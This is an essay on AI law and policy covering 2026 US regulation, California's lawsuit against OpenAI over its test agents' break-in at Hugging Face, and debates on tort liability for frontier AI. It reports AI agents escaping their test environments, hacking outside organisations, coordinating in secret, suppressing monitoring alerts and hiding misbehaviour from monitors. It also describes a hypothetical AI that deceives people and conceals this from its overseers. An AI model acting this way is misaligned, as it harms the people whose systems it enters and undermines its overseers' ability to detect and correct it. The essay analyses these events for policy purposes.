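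Conner accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and that another administration might have treated Mythos the same way. He mainly objects to secret, unlimited discretion. In his hypothetical examples, officials delay one company's model while approving a competitor's, or give one political party early access before an election, and nobody outside knows. The administration was already in a separate dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, so it is reasonable to worry about retaliation.

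The agencies reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August, roughly on time, but the administration did not publish it. Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for Lawfare, that the public does not know which models the framework covers or who may read it. It is also unclear whether developers can still share covered models with foreign governments. That could affect safety testing, because the UK's AI Security Institute was among those that tested Fable's safeguards before its release.

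The government's treatment of OpenAI in June and July can fairly be called licensing, because it approved the company's customers and then its general release. Anthropic's case was closer to a product recall, since Fable had already been on sale for three days. Whether every new frontier model now needs approval depends on a document that is not public.

The main benefit of this approach was speed. Anthropic had a new safeguard running within 19 days of the order, and the government did not have to wait for anyone to suffer harm. But Italy's privacy regulator got ChatGPT changed in about four weeks in 2023 and published its legal grounds and conditions, so regulators can act quickly without much secrecy. Commerce had a good reason to withhold details of a hacking technique, but not to leave the standard for future models unclear. Anthropic argued that no developer could release a new model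 if a single narrow bypass justified a recall, because all known safeguards have such weaknesses.

### The September accord

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

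On 3 December the companies agreed to the accord's first deadlines. They are to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. By the end of January 2027 they are to write standards for their internal controls and create independent committees to review whether they are keeping to the accord. *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, adds that nobody had yet fully defined the "key areas" the controls should monitor. The companies could therefore hire their auditors before deciding what the auditors should check.

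The accord could add outside audits, which SB 53 does not require and which were part of the bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. It also covers Meta, which rejected the EU's code. But it is nonbinding and sets no penalty for missing a deadline. The administration's actions in June may still give companies a reason to comply. A company that publicly and falsely claimed to have met the commitments could also face a consumer-protection suit for deception.

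### Congress and the future of state laws

The federal government may also override the state rules. In a December 2025 executive order, Trump sought to discourage state AI regulation and asked for a single national framework (Morrison Foerster, 2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so replacing SB 53 would take an act of Congress.

On 4 June 2026, US Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. It would freeze state laws on AI development for three years and require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*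 (2026) said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

Senate negotiators were working on a separate draft in September. It would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, as Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Congress had passed neither draft by early December.

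Either draft would probably suspend most of SB 53 and the RAISE Act, because those laws regulate the development of AI models. The House draft might spare SB 243, California's law on companion chatbots, because it covers how companies run a product. Under the Senate draft, developers would have fewer duties under state law, but the federal government would have statutory authority to do openly what Commerce did in June.

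The effect on private lawsuits is harder to predict. The families suing OpenAI rely mainly on general state law on negligence and product liability, which was not written for AI. Small differences in wording can decide whether a federal statute blocks such claims. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that a federal ban on additional state "requirements" for medical devices blocked injury suits over devices the federal regulator had approved. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), the Court let a suit over a boat engine proceed, partly because the federal boating statute overrode only a state "law or regulation" and expressly preserved liability under common law.

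A federal duty of care could help injured people if they can sue under it, because they would no longer have to argue that each state's courts recognise such a duty. If only a federal agency can enforce it, and the same statute blocks state claims, they could be left unable to sue anyone.

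## The Hugging Face attack and California's suit against OpenAI

Legislators wrote SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's safety duties with disasters in mind, but the first major court case over a model's dangerous capabilities came from a smaller event. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, the model-sharing website. The attack injured nobody, but no human directed it and OpenAI did not notice it for days. California sued OpenAI over the attack in November.

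### What the agents reached

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that an autonomous AI system broke into part of the company's network over a weekend. Hugging Face did not yet know whose system it was. Five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible, including an unreleased one running without the usual safety filters. The models had apparently targeted Hugging Face as a likely source of answers to the test OpenAI had set them.

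Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 events. It found that the agents had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but found no sign that they had tampered with the public models and datasets on its site. It rebuilt some machines, replaced credentials and brought in outside investigators, but did not publish what this cost.

The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. Lecher (2026), in *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI*, puts the number at 700. OpenAI says it learned what had happened only when Hugging Face told it, days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had missed or failed to act on several earlier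 signs that its models were getting out of their test environments.

Modal Labs, another technology company, said an OpenAI agent had reached its systems too, according to Fortune (2026). *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists other cases from the state's complaint, involving the code repository RubyGems, a German wiki, the Wikimedia Foundation and Australian government websites. Some agents reached employee records with names, birth dates and addresses, and others gained administrator access to important systems inside OpenAI.

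### From a letter to a lawsuit

State officials acted first. On 3 August, Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, announced a letter to OpenAI from 15 states (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). The states told OpenAI to preserve its records, protect employees who report harmful conduct, and stop the kind of testing that led to the attack until it could show that the tests were safe (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

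The letter could not force OpenAI to stop testing, but its demand to preserve records had some legal weight. Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records* quotes a warning that a court might punish OpenAI for losing evidence if a lawsuit followed.

Alabama went further later that month and subpoenaed OpenAI to find out whether the company had broken the state's law against deceptive trade practices, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). In September, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation. He served a subpoena on 30 September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

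Eight states were the first to sue over the agents, in their 14 October complaints, which mainly concern ChatGPT and children. At least five had signed the August letter. Bernard and Hendrix found that the complaints also cite OpenAI's admissions about the Hugging Face attack and raise concerns about "rogue" agents that commit computer crimes or act deceptively against a user's intentions. Iowa added a separate count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. The other seven states mostly use the attack to support a broader argument that OpenAI's safety claims were false.

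California's complaint of 16 November concerns only the agents. Bonta filed it in San Francisco Superior Court against the OpenAI Foundation, the company's nonprofit parent, and OpenAI Group PBC, the business the foundation controls. Bonta is a Democrat, and Republicans signed the August letter, so concern about the attack crosses party lines.

### Unfair competition

One of California's two claims rests on its Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Despite the law's name, the state does not have to show any harm to a competitor.

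Bonta's main allegation is that OpenAI deceived the public by saying it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, when it had removed their safeguards and was running them in an environment with known flaws. To win on this point, the state has to show that the statements were likely to mislead the public. It doesn't have to prove that anyone relied on them or lost money, which a private plaintiff would usually have to do.

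OpenAI could answer that its statements were too general to deceive anyone, or that it had openly discussed the risks. Bonta says in the complaint that OpenAI has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. That supports his argument that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", but it also makes it harder for him to argue that the company hid the danger. The state will need to find specific promises about monitoring or containment and show that OpenAI was not keeping them.

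A practice can also be "unfair" without being deceptive. California courts have used several tests of unfairness, one of which weighs the harm a practice causes against its usefulness. OpenAI would argue that testing dangerous skills is useful because a developer needs to know what a model can do before selling it. The state can accept that and still argue that OpenAI should have tested the models somewhere more secure.

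The law allows a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation, and *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Bonta wants the penalty from each defendant found responsible. The total depends almost entirely on what a judge counts as a violation. If each of 80 losses of control were one violation, the two defendants together would owe at most $400,000. If each of a million Californians who read a misleading statement were one violation, they would owe at most $5 billion. Courts have sometimes counted violations broadly. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of surgical mesh, at $1,250 per violation.

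### Public nuisance

The other claim is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance. California has to prove that the testing substantially and unreasonably interferes with a right the public shares, that the interference affects a considerable number of people, and that OpenAI's conduct was a substantial cause of it.

Bonta argues that anyone who relies on a computer connected to the internet is exposed, and should not have to pay for protection against OpenAI's experiments. OpenAI could reply that its agents broke into particular systems with particular owners, so any injury was private, and that a risk of future attacks does not yet interfere with anything. The state's best answer is that the break-ins were repeated and hit unrelated organisations, which looks more like a continuing hazard than a single attack would.

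California courts have accepted ambitious nuisance claims before. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), an appeals court upheld liability for three companies that had promoted lead paint for use in homes while knowing it was dangerous. The companies later settled for $305 million. But that case concerned a known poison in many houses. Judges elsewhere have been wary of extending nuisance law. In a 2021 ruling that does not bind California courts, Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment, in part because it did not want nuisance law to govern how companies make and sell lawful products.

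If the state wins, the judge can order abatement, meaning that OpenAI would have to remove the hazard. Bonta also wants an injunction against the unfair practices and the return of money that people and organisations lost because of them. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) adds that Bonta wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices. The injunction would probably matter most because it could control how OpenAI tests unreleased models, whereas most of the legal pressure on developers so far has concerned products already on sale.

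### Why California did not sue under SB 53

Neither of the two statutes on the front page of the complaint is SB 53, the state's own law on frontier AI. That may seem odd, since the law covers agents that escape a developer's control. But the attack fits poorly with the four kinds of "critical safety incident" that a developer has to report:

| What SB 53 covers | How the Hugging Face attack compares |
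|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to, or copying or changing of, a model's weights that causes death or bodily injury | No known injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | The right kind of event, a cyberattack without human oversight, but nowhere near the required harm |
| Loss of control that causes death or bodily injury | OpenAI lost control, but there was no known injury |
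| A model's deception of its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk | Arguable |

The deception category is the state's best chance. The agents coordinated the attack on a secret message board, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Bonta also alleges that OpenAI's models conceal misbehaviour from the systems that monitor them. The law exempts deception in a test designed to elicit it, but OpenAI seems to have been testing cybersecurity skills rather than honesty, so the exemption may not help it.

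The state would still have to show that the deception materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. A secret message board used to find the answers to a test is alarming, but OpenAI could argue that it is far less serious than an attack that kills 50 people.

Even if the attack qualifies, SB 53 only requires OpenAI to report it. A claim based on the definition would therefore be that OpenAI reported the attack late, and it might have reported on time.

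The state could instead have argued that OpenAI broke the safety framework it published on 28 May 2026, about six weeks before the attack. OpenAI described the framework as applying only the relevant parts of its broader, older safety policy (OpenAI, 2026). Bonta accuses the company of breaking its internal policies, but doing so would violate SB 53 only if it also broke a promise in the framework that the law covers. SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but a claim under that provision would invite an argument over whether a weak test environment poses such a risk.

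General law avoids most of these arguments. It requires no minimum number of deaths, and it lets the state ask for an injunction, while SB 53 provides for fines. But neither of the older laws specifies how secure a developer's test environment has to be, so a judge would have to decide that after the event, with help from experts on each side.

This kind of incident is also hard to classify under European rules. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that flooding a wiki with agents' posts is not clearly a security breach or a serious harm under the EU code that OpenAI signed.

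### How much OpenAI disclosed

Outsiders learned about the wiki episode from researchers led by a group called the Nightingale Collective. The researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on DSEwiki, a German site for software developers that had received about 20 edits in a decade. They published their findings on 4 September, and the next day OpenAI admitted that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Reuters reported that the company's leaders had known about it for weeks.

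OpenAI had by then published a 37-page technical report on the Hugging Face attack, dated 26 August. Two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis the same day. But Fortune notes that OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. That window excluded much of the period in which OpenAI might have prevented the attack, since the company had missed warning signs weeks before the breach.

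According to the complaint, OpenAI recently admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, something neither report was meant to cover. That number comes from the state's summary of what OpenAI said, and "lost control" could describe anything from a brief, harmless lapse to an attack on another company. Still, it is much higher than the few well-known incidents would have suggested.

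The state also alleges that OpenAI "thwarted" the investigation by refusing to give details about all the incidents it knew of. It says the company answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts, redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and only high-level descriptions of selected incidents. OpenAI may have had legitimate reasons to withhold some details, such as protecting the organisations its agents had reached or keeping hacking methods secret. It could also have been negotiating what to hand over, since Bonta sued only 47 days after serving the September subpoena.

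California's subpoena therefore produced a striking number but apparently not the records behind it. Bonta could ask a court to enforce the subpoena. Suing also gives him discovery, so his lawyers can question OpenAI's engineers under oath, and other plaintiffs could later use whatever enters the public record.

Public disclosure also carries a risk for the company. Boone reports that Bonta used OpenAI's publications against it, including an October report that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. Bonta also cited a later research paper on how more capable models become harder to supervise. A developer that publishes nothing gives prosecutors less to quote, so if courts treat disclosure only as evidence of guilt, other developers may decide to publish less. That would make later investigations slower and more expensive.

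### OpenAI's reply and its earlier safeguards

OpenAI responded that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It said it had notified the affected organisations, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for disclosing misbehaviour by its models. It also said it would keep working with Bonta's office.

The complaint about being singled out has some truth to it. CNN's *OpenAI subpoenaed by Alabama attorney general over Hugging Face hack* (2026) notes that Meta and Anthropic also disclosed unsanctioned actions by their systems during cybersecurity tests. That would not excuse OpenAI if it misled people about its own tests, but it does make the nuisance claim look like a less complete remedy, because an order against OpenAI would not restrict how the other developers test.

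The company had made most of its announced changes well before the suit. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes these steps:

- Immediately after the attack, OpenAI paused its most advanced models in research systems where they could run code or use tools to reach the internet. It then let some of this work resume under tighter controls.
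- It stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the newest models it planned to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold.
- It separated risky work more strictly from the internet and from other internal networks.
- It expanded automated monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations that give tools to models above a certain capability. If staff cannot rule out a serious breach within 30 minutes of an alert, they are supposed to pause the activity.

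The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors. A $400,000 penalty would therefore cost OpenAI only about as much as monitoring $2 million worth of computing, so fining the company per incident would give it little financial reason to use the safeguards.

The attack and the public alarm that followed probably did more than any official to bring about OpenAI's first safeguards. OpenAI says it paused some work immediately after the attack, before the 15 states sent their letter. It also had a separate reason to be careful, because on 7 August it determined that its next model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities. The states' letter could plausibly have influenced some of the changes OpenAI announced, since it asked for a halt to unsafe tests and came out 15 days before the announcement. California's suit cannot have caused those changes, because OpenAI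 announced them 90 days before the suit.

An injunction could still help by preventing OpenAI from dropping these measures later. The music publishers got that kind of protection for Anthropic's lyric filters. Monitoring that uses so much computing power is far more tempting to cut than a lyric filter, especially if competitors don't pay for similar monitoring.

### What the companies that were hacked could do

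Hugging Face had been the obvious private plaintiff because it had a named attacker, detailed logs and real expenses. It had reported the break-in to the police before it knew who was responsible. But once OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent". The two companies investigated the attack together, and OpenAI gave Hugging Face access to its models without the filters that had blocked some of the forensic work. OpenAI presented this as a partnership in the title of its announcement (OpenAI, 2026).

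Boone's and Smalley's reports on California's case both list other lawsuits against OpenAI, but neither mentions one by Hugging Face or any other organisation that the agents reached. Hugging Face's incentives help explain this, since it depends on goodwill among AI developers and a lawsuit would expose its own security to discovery. Its known losses also look small beside the cost of fighting a company as rich as OpenAI.

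A company that did want to sue would face difficult questions about intent and responsibility. The main US anti-hacking statute lets a victim claim compensation if it lost at least $5,000 within a year, which is easy to show because investigators' bills can count. But the statute covers someone who intentionally gets into a computer without permission. OpenAI intended to run a test, and nobody there seems to have told the agents to enter Hugging Face's systems. A court would have to decide whether a developer is responsible for an intrusion it did not choose, and whether an AI agent can have an intention.

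Negligence does not require intent, so Hugging Face could argue that OpenAI failed to contain models it knew were dangerous. But California courts generally refuse to award damages for purely financial harm in negligence cases. In 2019 the state's highest court rejected claims by local businesses that had lost customers after a huge gas leak near Los Angeles, because the leak had not damaged their property. Hugging Face could say that the agents damaged its servers by altering them, but much of its cost was probably staff time and consultants.

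The people whose personal details were exposed have smaller individual losses, though they could sue together in a class action. California's privacy law lets people claim fixed damages after some data breaches without proving a loss. But the law applies to the business that held the data and failed to protect it, so the defendant might be the organisation that OpenAI's agents attacked rather than OpenAI.

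Private plaintiffs can also sue under the Unfair Competition Law, but only if they lost money or property, and they can recover what the defendant took from them rather than full damages. OpenAI took little from Hugging Face that it could return. Bonta can seek penalties and an injunction without having lost anything, so the state is in a much stronger position than Hugging Face.

### The promises in OpenAI's restructuring

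Bonta had obtained safety commitments from OpenAI a year earlier through an unusual source of power, his authority over charities. State attorneys general in the United States supervise charitable assets, and OpenAI began as a nonprofit. It therefore needed California and Delaware not to object when it wanted to turn its business arm into a more conventional for-profit company.

According to *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), the California Attorney General's office investigated and negotiated for a year and a half. On 28 October 2025, Bonta announced concessions on safety, the use of charitable assets and keeping OpenAI in California. Under the terms, the nonprofit kept control of the new company. Directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits, when deciding safety and security questions. A safety committee of the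 nonprofit's board can require precautions, including halting a model's release. Delaware obtained similar terms.

Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), citing Politico, describes the agreement with California as binding. Its terms give Bonta some of the most direct controls that any US official has obtained over a developer's safety decisions, and he got them without going to trial or proving that anyone had been hurt. He could do so only because OpenAI wanted his approval for its plan, whereas Anthropic, Google and Meta did not need his approval for a comparable one.

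The commitments did not prevent the Hugging Face attack nine months later. The committee could stop a release, but that power was of little use because the models did harm while OpenAI was still testing them. The committee oversaw the company's review of the attack, and its authority also covers how OpenAI develops its models, so Bonta could ask what the committee knew about the earlier warning signs.

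Elon Musk, a cofounder of OpenAI and an early donor, had filed a private suit in 2024 to hold the company to its founding promises. He argued that it had abandoned its charitable purpose to make money. His *Second Amended Complaint* (2025) includes claims for breach of charitable trust, unfair competition, false advertising and racketeering. The Sacramento Bee reported that he wanted more than $130 billion from OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest backer.

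In March 2025 Judge Gonzalez Rogers, who later oversaw the Meta settlement, refused to block OpenAI's restructuring before Musk's case went to trial. Bonta and Delaware's attorney general were negotiating over the same plan and could withhold their consent, so OpenAI had to satisfy them but not Musk. The restructuring went through in October 2025, and Musk's case did not reach trial until spring 2026. The case had not undone the new structure by November 2026, when California named the for-profit company as a defendant.

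Musk's trial did produce evidence that others could use. In May 2026 EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 labour, charitable and civic groups, cited that evidence when it asked Bonta to revisit his agreement, which the coalition had no power to reopen itself. Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026) argues that the agreement had failed to protect the nonprofit's mission or its money.

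## Whether tort law can reach dangerous capabilities before a disaster

None of the organisations that OpenAI's agents broke into is known to have sued. If a model helped someone build a biological weapon, many people could sue, but too late to prevent the deaths. Legal scholars disagree about whether the threat of those lawsuits could make developers careful enough beforehand, and about what kind of liability would work best.

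### Weil's case for making developers pay

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argues that liability should be the main way of governing AI. Weil starts from the economics of pollution. AI developers take risks whose costs fall mostly on other people, so the law should make developers bear them. A tax suits carbon dioxide because economists can estimate the damage from each tonne, while nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular power station. With AI, it is much harder to set the right tax but easier to trace a harm to the company responsible.

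In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil favours strict liability for frontier AI, comparing it to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger, activities to which courts already apply that standard. Under negligence law, a company's liability depends mainly on whether it followed established safety practices, but nobody yet knows how to make very capable models reliably safe. A strictly liable developer has to pay for any harm, so it has a reason to look for better methods.

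Because courts move slowly, Weil would prefer legislatures to set these rules. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has drafted a model bill that would impose strict liability for catastrophic harm. It would allow class actions and suits by attorneys general, and give victims six years to sue after discovering an injury.

### What a near miss should cost

Strict liability does little to deter a disaster so large that the developer could never pay for it. Weil proposes awarding punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse, so that developers pay for having risked a catastrophe even when none happened.

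Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a formula for each plaintiff's punitive award:

*S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)*

- *N* is the expected harm that would be too large to compensate, which is the chance of a catastrophe multiplied by its cost.
- *CP* is the plaintiff's ordinary damages, and *CT* is the total expected harm that courts could compensate.
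- *EP* measures how closely the plaintiff's injury is connected to the catastrophic risk. If precautions that halve the risk of such an injury also halve the catastrophic risk, *EP* is 1. If they cut it by only 10%, *EP* is 0.2.
- *EA* is the average of that measure across all the harms that courts could compensate.

Weil imagines an AI system running a trial of a risky drug. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its overseers. The drug injures 100 patients, causing each $100,000 of harm. A jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, so the expected harm, *N*, is $2 billion. If all the injuries are equally connected to that risk, each patient gets $20 million in punitive damages on top of $100,000 in compensation.

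Suppose that deception injured only half the patients, with an *EP* of 1, and the system injured the others by misreading a dosage table, with an *EP* of 0.2. The average *EP* is 0.6, so each deceived patient gets about $33 million and each of the others about $7 million. The developer still pays $2 billion in total, but five-sixths of it is for the deception. In an online discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil accepted that liability might otherwise lead companies to eliminate small accidents without doing much about the catastrophic risk.

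The $20 million award is also too low unless the drug-trial accident was almost certain to happen. If the chance was only 10%, the developer would expect to pay a tenth of the $2 billion. Read literally, the formula corrects for this, because *CT* would be the expected harm at the time of deployment, or $1 million, and each patient would get $200 million. But Weil also suggests that juries could instead estimate the harm that actually occurred, which would remove the correction.

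US law is a bigger obstacle. Courts generally require malice or recklessness before they award punitive damages. The Supreme Court also held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards above a single-digit ratio of punitive to compensatory damages would satisfy due process. In Weil's example the ratio is 200 to 1. At 9 to 1, the patients would get $90 million in total punitive damages, or 4.5% of what the scheme requires. Weil points out that some precedents support higher ratios and that legislatures could change the rules. A legislature could drop the malice or recklessness requirement, but it could not override a constitutional limit.

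Juries would also have to quantify the risk of a catastrophe. Weil proposes that evaluators estimate, for each way a model could cause one, whether the model is capable of it and how likely it would be to do it. Those estimates would be rough, but as Weil argues, regulators need similar ones to decide how strict a rule should be, and must make them before anything has gone wrong.

### Ramakrishnan's defence of negligence

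Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), argues that negligence is a better basis than strict liability for suits against developers. Strict liability makes a developer pay for all the harm its model causes, although the developer receives only part of the benefit. For example, if a developer must pay whenever people use its model's answers about safe doses of a common medicine to harm themselves, it will probably make the model refuse such questions too often, even if the answers help far more people than they hurt.

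Weil would use grants and tax credits to reward useful AI. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not change the developer's decision about the medicine, because the developer would get the money whether or not the model answered. A subsidy for each useful answer might work, but an agency would struggle to run one.

Weil and Ramakrishnan also disagree about behaviour that nobody knew how to prevent. In a 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan quotes, Weil argues that negligence law fails here because the developer did not omit any reasonable precaution. Ramakrishnan answers that releasing the model can itself be careless. Pennsylvania's highest court has held that a company is negligent if it sells a drug that it should know is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan found no AI developer that had argued in its defence that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to prevent.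 Developers have instead said that they took reasonable precautions.

Ramakrishnan proposes two reforms that courts could make without new legislation. One would widen the duty of care to cover some financial and emotional harm. The other, a "behavioral malfunction doctrine", would let a plaintiff take a case to a jury without further evidence that the developer had been careless when a model does something plainly wrong, such as encouraging a user to commit suicide. Courts already allow this for accidents that normally happen only through carelessness, such as a barrel falling out of a warehouse window.

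The malfunction doctrine would save plaintiffs money, and they may also need it because independent experts are scarce. Many people who test models for dangerous capabilities used to work for the developers, and some may still own shares in them. The testers' organisations also depend on the developers for access to models.

Ramakrishnan nevertheless concludes that even improved negligence law would not be enough, and that the government urgently needs to regulate frontier AI in advance. In September 2024, Ramakrishnan wrote in the Wall Street Journal that such regulation might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged. The new article says they are now emerging.

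### Critics of wide liability

Other writers worry that tort law would reach too far. In *How Should AI Liability Work*, Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, compares supporters of AI liability to earlier generations of tort reformers. He accepts that most of them mean well and that they have a point about safety, but he prefers private standards that come with some protection from lawsuits. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, also opposes broad liability.

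Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law, supported a proposed ten-year federal ban on state AI rules. According to *The case for AI liability* (Weil, 2025), Frazier argues that differing state liability rules would hold back innovation and put small developers at a disadvantage. He also thinks it is too early to rely on existing tort law, because the norms of AI are still forming.

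The concern that rules will differ between states is reasonable. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect that states could disagree about liability for AI misuse, as they have about gunmakers' liability for mass shootings. But companies that make cars and medicines already deal with different tort law in each state. Weil objects that blocking state rules without a federal replacement would leave a gap.

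Some scholars reject a single standard for all AI. *Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) opposes blanket strict liability, while Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, would apply different rules to different uses and types of harm. Much of the dispute between Weil and Ramakrishnan concerns narrower cases in which a very capable model might do enormous damage. Any form of liability faces several obstacles in these cases.

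### No damages without an injury

Courts usually can't award damages until someone gets hurt. Weil argues that liability can still influence developers before then, because they respond to what they expect to pay. Punitive damages for near misses would make them expect to pay more.

But if nobody has suffered a loss that a court will compensate, *CP* is zero and so is the punitive award, however alarming the near miss was. Weil also accepts that the scheme works poorly if developers think warning shots are unlikely. If a model behaved well until it could do enormous damage, courts would have nothing to punish beforehand.

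Some harms would never lead to a successful claim. Suppose Meta releases a model that anyone can download, and Chinese developers learn from it. OpenAI speeds up in response, and its rushed model injures someone. Weil concedes that the victim could not plausibly hold Meta liable, and suggests that governments may need to regulate open releases directly.

### Criminals who use a model

If a criminal uses a model to attack someone, the developer can argue that the criminal alone is responsible. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts now tend to accept this argument only if the misuse was unforeseeable. Developers will find this hard to show, because they have publicly warned about misuse. Still, some courts have protected gunmakers even from claims over foreseeable misuse.

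Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability for every misuse would clearly go too far. A beginner might learn programming from a model well enough to hack into someone's cryptocurrency wallet and empty it. It seems wrong to make the developer pay just because its model taught programming well.

Strict liability could be limited to abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens, but deciding which capabilities count is difficult. A model that can attack a power grid on its own seems to qualify. It is less clear whether one that only finds flaws in complicated software does, because companies need that capability to defend themselves. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence because it lets a court weigh the danger against the benefits and the available safeguards.

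Misuse is therefore a serious obstacle but not a complete one. In 2008 Florida's Supreme Court held that an organisation holding anthrax had a duty to guard against someone stealing it and using it to kill. A court could apply similar reasoning to a developer that failed to protect a dangerous model's weights from theft.

### Proving what caused the harm

Under negligence law, a victim must prove that the developer's carelessness, and not just its model, caused the injury. Suppose a developer skips a month of safety tests, and the model later gives someone dangerous advice. The victim must show that the tests would have revealed the problem and that the developer would then have fixed it or held back the model. Weil sees this requirement as another reason for strict liability, because it is so hard to meet when nobody fully understands how the model works.

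Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the requirement when the evidence of carelessness is strong. In a 1962 case, a ship's captain decided not to search for a missing sailor last seen more than five hours earlier. Nobody could prove that a search would have saved him, but the court still awarded full damages.

This leniency helps only if the victim knows which model was involved. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can keep records of how people use it. If it lets people download the model, an attacker can run it without leaving such records, so victims will find it harder to sue. Liability can therefore give developers a reason to choose the riskier kind of release. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence law at least reduces this problem, because a jury can find that allowing downloads was careless.

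### Losses that are only financial

The rule that would make it hard for Hugging Face to recover purely financial losses could also block claims by people an AI agent defrauds. Ramakrishnan imagines a famous stock trader whose talking parrot escapes and seems to give share tips. Someone who follows the tips and loses money can't sue the trader. Under the same rule, a developer that carelessly releases an agent that cheats a stranger out of their savings may owe the victim nothing.

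Ramakrishnan wants to close this gap with a wider duty of care. Developers would have to take reasonable care not to release agents whose actions would be crimes or intentional torts if a person did them. This duty is much narrower than a duty to prevent all financial loss. It also has some support in a 2023 decision by New York's highest court, which let the victim of a fraud sue an investment bank for failing to supervise the employee responsible. A developer has an even closer connection to its agent than a bank has to its employee, because the developer made the agent.

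The reform might also help companies like Hugging Face. Ramakrishnan describes a model that keeps entering a company's database without damaging it, so the company has to pay to investigate the intrusions and protect itself. To compensate the company, a court would have to base a new duty on the federal anti-hacking law. Weil's punitive damages might need the same reform, since they depend on the plaintiff having a loss that a court will compensate.

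### Models that stay inside the company

Product liability covers products that a company sells or distributes, so it does not cover a model that only the developer's staff use or one that someone steals from the developer's servers. Ramakrishnan and Weil agree that this gap exists. It matters because OpenAI was still testing the models that attacked Hugging Face.

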